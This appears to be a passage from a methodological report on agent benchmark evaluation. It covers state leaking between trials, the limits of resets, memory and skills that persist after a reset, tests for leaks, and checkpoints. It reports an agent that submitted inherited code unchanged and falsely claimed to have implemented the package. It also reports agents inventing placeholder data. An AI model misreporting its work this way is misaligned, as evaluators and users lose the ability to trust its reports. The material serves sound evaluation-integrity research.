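Leftover work can also make the next run worse. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent submitted its work as complete but failed the hidden tests. It then gave five other models the original request and the leftover work, without mentioning the earlier attempt. On the programming tasks, the models succeeded 51–72% of the time from a clean start and 13–34% from the leftovers, even though half of the leftover versions already passed at least 98.4% of the tests.

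On these tasks, every agent looked at the inherited changes, and none threw them away and started over. In most failed runs, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash read the inherited code, ran the visible tests and submitted without changing any files. It then reported, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." The agent claimed someone else's work as its own, which is the reverse of mistaking its own traces for a discovery.

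Li and colleagues kept only failed attempts, so their figures don't show the average effect of leftovers. A successful attempt would probably help the next agent, as the git history did. An evaluator who doesn't know what is in the environment can't tell whether a score is too high or too low.

### Why the trials are no longer independent

Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time from a clean start, and a successful trial leaves its solution where every later trial can copy it. Over five trials in a row, the chance of success rises from 40% to 64%, 78%, 87% and then 92%. The average is 72%, and running more trials would move it further from the true 40%, because only the first trial starts clean.

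The error is larger for measures of consistency. Some benchmarks report the chance that an agent succeeds in all of several trials. With a 40% chance of success in each of five independent trials, that would be 0.4⁵, or about 1%. With the shared solution it is 40%, because once the first trial succeeds, the rest do too.

Trials can also become dependent even if no agent reads what an earlier run left behind. Anthropic gives the example of several trials that fail because the machine has run out of memory. These failures share one cause, but they can be mistaken for repeated evidence that the agent is weak.

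### What each kind of reset restores

| Method | Restores | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files, or a git reset | Files in the working folder | Running programs, installed packages, caches elsewhere |
| Fresh container | Files and programs inside the container | Shared folders, caches on the host machine, separate databases |
| Virtual-machine snapshot | Running programs and, if included, the disk | Shared drives, anything on other machines |
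| Database rollback | The contents of that database | Files, cached copies of old entries, emails already sent |
| Dated snapshot of the web | The pages agents can read | Traces published before that date, posts on live sites |

Outside accounts survive all five, and so does a memory store if it is kept somewhere the reset doesn't cover.

Deleting files is the weakest way to reset an environment. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a faster way to save and restore sandboxes, points out that a git reset undoes file edits but leaves running programs as they were. In the lake example, someone could delete lake_temps.csv while a notebook program still held the invented temperatures in memory. The next run could then plot them without opening any file.

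A virtual-machine snapshot can restore running programs but not the file system. *DeltaBox* lists this limitation for Firecracker, a lightweight virtual-machine system. The evaluator has to restore the disk separately, to its state when the snapshot was taken.

Fully resetting a phone takes several minutes, according to *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), which trains agents to use phones. The training software therefore returns to the home screen after each attempt and does a full reset only periodically, so files and clipboard contents can carry over. The paper treats these leftovers as useful practice for real phones, which always have some. Partial resets are reasonable for training, but they would be a poor way to measure how an agent does on one task.

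For web research, a dated snapshot stops agents from finding pages created after that date. It would keep out the BrowseComp query pages only if it predates the first agents' attempts at the test. A snapshot also changes what the test measures, because working on the live web includes looking things up, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes. But live sites change and login details expire, so two runs a month apart may not face the same task. A compromise is to control only what can carry over between runs. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) gives every experimental condition the same ordinary web pages but a separate search index and cache, so nothing an agent retrieves in one condition turns up in another.

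### Resets that happen at the wrong time

Even a perfect reset can fail to protect the next run if something changes the environment afterwards. Casheekar and Tangirala tested this with pairs of runs on a small web service. In run A, a fixed script asked the service to save a value, sometimes after a delay. Run B then set its own starting value and checked whether that value was still there.

When both runs shared the service, A changed B's result in 150 of 200 pairs. In those pairs, A's value was delayed, so it arrived after B had started and replaced B's starting value. The other 50 pairs had no delay, so B's starting value overwrote A's. The problem disappeared in all 200 pairs when the runs stored their values separately. It also disappeared when the software waited for A's request to finish, restored the starting value and checked it before starting B. Casheekar and Tangirala designed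 the delays to cause this problem, so the rate of 150 in 200 doesn't measure how common it is.

Evaluators can also contaminate the environment. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring program resets a database and replays the correct solution in it for comparison, but never restores the agent's version. The benchmark's own software records the agent's result before the reset, so its first score isn't affected. But the researchers' harness read the database again afterwards, and the evaluators mistook the solution their own software had left there for the agent's work. The database would have been the same if the agent had done nothing but say goodbye.

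### When the instructions are reset but the memory isn't

An agent's instructions are easy to restore because they are usually in one readable file. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested whether restoring them also restores the agent's behaviour. The agent began with instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced these with instructions to give quick, decisive answers, and let the agent save notes from conversations with users who rewarded speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original instructions but kept the notes.

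Another model rated how decisive the agent's answers were on five workplace problems, such as whether to install a security update without complete information.

| Instructions | Notes | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 |
| Changed | None | 7.0 |
| Changed | Kept | 7.0 |
| Restored | Kept | 5.4 |

The change in instructions had raised the score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after Tallam restored the original instructions. Comparing only the instruction files would not have revealed the problem.

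The notes probably caused this, but it may not have been a malfunction. They recorded that users liked fast, confident answers, so an agent that took the notes seriously would have had a reason to be decisive regardless of its instructions. The experiment was also small, with one model and five problems.

A follow-up with two other models is harder to interpret. This time the notes were 50 generic technical questions and answers, with no preference for speed. Tallam used a numerical representation of meaning to measure how far each answer had moved from the agent's original answer. About 80% of the change remained after Tallam restored the instructions but kept the notes. The answers had moved about as far as they did when Tallam changed only the instructions. Tallam acknowledges that almost any addition to the context might have had this effect.

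Clearing the notes as well would give an exact reset in this setup. The model's weights never changed, and with the original instructions and an empty memory it would receive the same input as before. Any remaining difference would therefore come from the randomness in its answers.

### Defective skills that outlast their removal

Deleting only the notes known to be bad is less reliable, because the agent may have used those notes to write others. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, studied an agent that wrote short pieces of advice, called skills, after completing tasks. The harness gave the agent all its earlier skills whenever it worked on a task or wrote new skills. Over five rounds on 50 command-line tasks, the collection grew from 35 skills to 179. The success rate rose from 48% to 62% in the third round, then fell to 50%.

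Shang and colleagues identified eight harmful skills and tried two ways of cleaning up.

| Collection | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Third round | 62.3% |
| Fifth round | 50.0% |
| Fifth round, without the eight harmful skills | 51.7% |
| Fifth round, also without every skill derived from them | 56.7% |

In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts in git led to two more, for merging and rebasing code. Both stayed in the collection after the researchers removed the original, and the agent still failed four of seven git-related tasks in a separate test.

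The exact amounts recovered are uncertain because each success rate comes from 150 attempts at 50 tasks, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and removing the eight skills changed the result of only two or three attempts. The damage, which Shang and colleagues call irreversible, is so only when skills are cleaned up one at a time. If someone had saved the third-round collection, restoring it should have brought back the third-round performance, though it would also have removed any good skills the agent had written since.

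They recommend checking skills before the agent can use them. Their software checks each skill's format, compares the agent's performance with and without the skill on 14 other tasks, and asks a model to look for invented or contradictory advice. It then selects skills that improve results when used together. With only 37 skills, the agent reached 72% on the tasks it had learned from. On 25 new tasks, these skills raised its success rate from 32% to 44%.

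### How to test a reset

Three tests can show whether anything gets through. Each detects leftovers that the others can miss.

**Comparing file hashes with a baseline can show what a reset missed.** Before the first run, the operator records a hash of every file in the clean environment, then computes the hashes again after a run and a reset. Any file that is new, missing or different needs an explanation. Some files, such as system logs, change every time, so it helps to compare two untouched copies first to see what normally varies. The test can't detect data in running programs or on outside services.

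**Harmless markers can show what survives a reset.** During one run, a tester puts a different random string in every place an agent could leave something, such as the temporary folder, a cache, the database, the clipboard, the memory store and a private test account. After the reset, an ordinary program searches the next run's environment for the strings. Any string it finds shows where the leak is. As a control, the tester repeats the process without resetting the environment. If the program finds nothing then either, the search is broken. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests agents' memory across coding sessions, uses planted strings to check that hidden answers can't enter the agent's container, but doesn't treat this as proof against leaks through the network.

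**Varying the order of tasks can reveal leftovers.** An evaluator can run task A before task B, reset the environment, and then run B before A. If B's success rate depends on the order, something is probably carrying over, even if nobody knows where it is. In Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, running B first reduced the number of affected pairs from 150 to none. Their results barely varied, but a real agent's results do vary. If leftovers raised B's success rate from 40% to 60%, an evaluator would need about 100 runs in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

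For checkpoints that include running programs, evaluators can also compare behaviour before and after a restore. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) compares what the agent can see and how its work scores. The paper warns that matching results don't prove the two states are identical, especially if outside services are involved.

Readers of benchmark results usually can't tell how well the resets work. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documents for ten agent benchmarks. Eight clearly described a reset or a decision to keep the state, but only three gave full evidence for counting runs separately. None fully explained what happens to operations still running when the agent stops, though the question didn't apply to two of them. The sample wasn't random, and only one person coded the documents.

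### Long tasks need continuity

One objection to a clean start is that it throws away useful work, which an agent on a week-long project needs to keep from one day to the next. In CompAct-Bench, agents that inherited a partly finished repository did far better than those that started over.

An evaluator can reset the environment between tasks and still let chosen files pass between sessions of the same task. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) does this to test whether agents' saved files preserve a tendency to agree with the user. Each run starts from the same frozen baseline, so nothing passes from one run to the next. Within a run, the agent has a first conversation, during which it may save files. The software then clears the conversation, temporary notes and caches, and the agent answers follow-up questions in a second conversation with only the saved files. The two conversations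 count as one trial because the second depends on the first.

#### Checkpoints

A checkpoint saves the state of a long task so that the agent can return to it. If someone discovers on Thursday that the agent invented data on Wednesday, they can restore Tuesday's checkpoint and keep the good work from Monday and Tuesday. It's worth saving a checkpoint after each stage that passes an outside check.

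The files and the agent's history have to come from the same moment. If the harness restores an old history but leaves the newer files, the agent finds files it has no record of making, which is the problem in the lake example. If it restores the old files but keeps the newer history, the agent remembers work that no longer exists. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during training, therefore restores files, running programs and the model's context together. It avoids rebuilding the state by repeating the agent's actions, because some actions, such as adding a row to a table, have a different result the second time. *Planarian* (2026) also tells the agent what was restored and what happened in the abandoned attempts.

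The agent shouldn't be able to alter its own checkpoints. *AgentRewind* (2026) keeps them in a git repository outside the workspace. When it restores one, it deletes files the agent created, reverses edits and brings back deleted files, but only in the locations it tracks.

#### Separate areas and one-way movement

Checkpoints help after someone notices a problem. Keeping the agent's output away from its inputs can prevent one. A harness could divide the workspace like this:

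| Area | Who can write to it | What it would hold in the lake example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The user and the harness's download tool | Measurements from the server |
| Work | The agent | Scripts, notes and placeholder temperatures |
| Results | The harness | The trend, calculated from the inputs |

Material moves in one direction, from inputs to work to results, as samples do in an ancient-DNA laboratory. The agent can read the inputs but can't add to them. When the agent finishes its analysis code, the harness runs it with access only to the inputs area and saves the output in the results area. In the lake example, the server was down, so the inputs area is empty and the code stops with a missing-file error. The agent can still test its plot with placeholder numbers without having to remember that they are fake.

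When a later stage needs something the agent made, such as a cleaned version of the measurements, the harness can recreate it by running the agent's cleaning script on the inputs, then store it as derived data with a link to the originals. The user also needs a way to add data that arrives in an email or a conversation. Otherwise the system will reject real evidence because of how it arrived.

The operating system has to enforce the separation, since an agent that forgets where a file came from could also forget a rule about where to save it. Even strict separation doesn't stop a trace from leaving the workspace and coming back. If an agent files a test complaint in a public bug tracker, the download tool can later fetch that complaint into the inputs area, where it looks like a user wrote it.

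Casheekar and Tangirala propose an "open-effects record" for traces like this. Whenever an action starts or creates something that could outlast the run, the evaluator records the action, the system responsible, an identifier, its current status, and how it could affect the score or another run. The complaint's entry would include its web address. The harness could then delete the complaint and confirm it's gone, or exclude that address from later downloads. The record wouldn't have helped with the BrowseComp pages unless someone already knew that a search query could create one.
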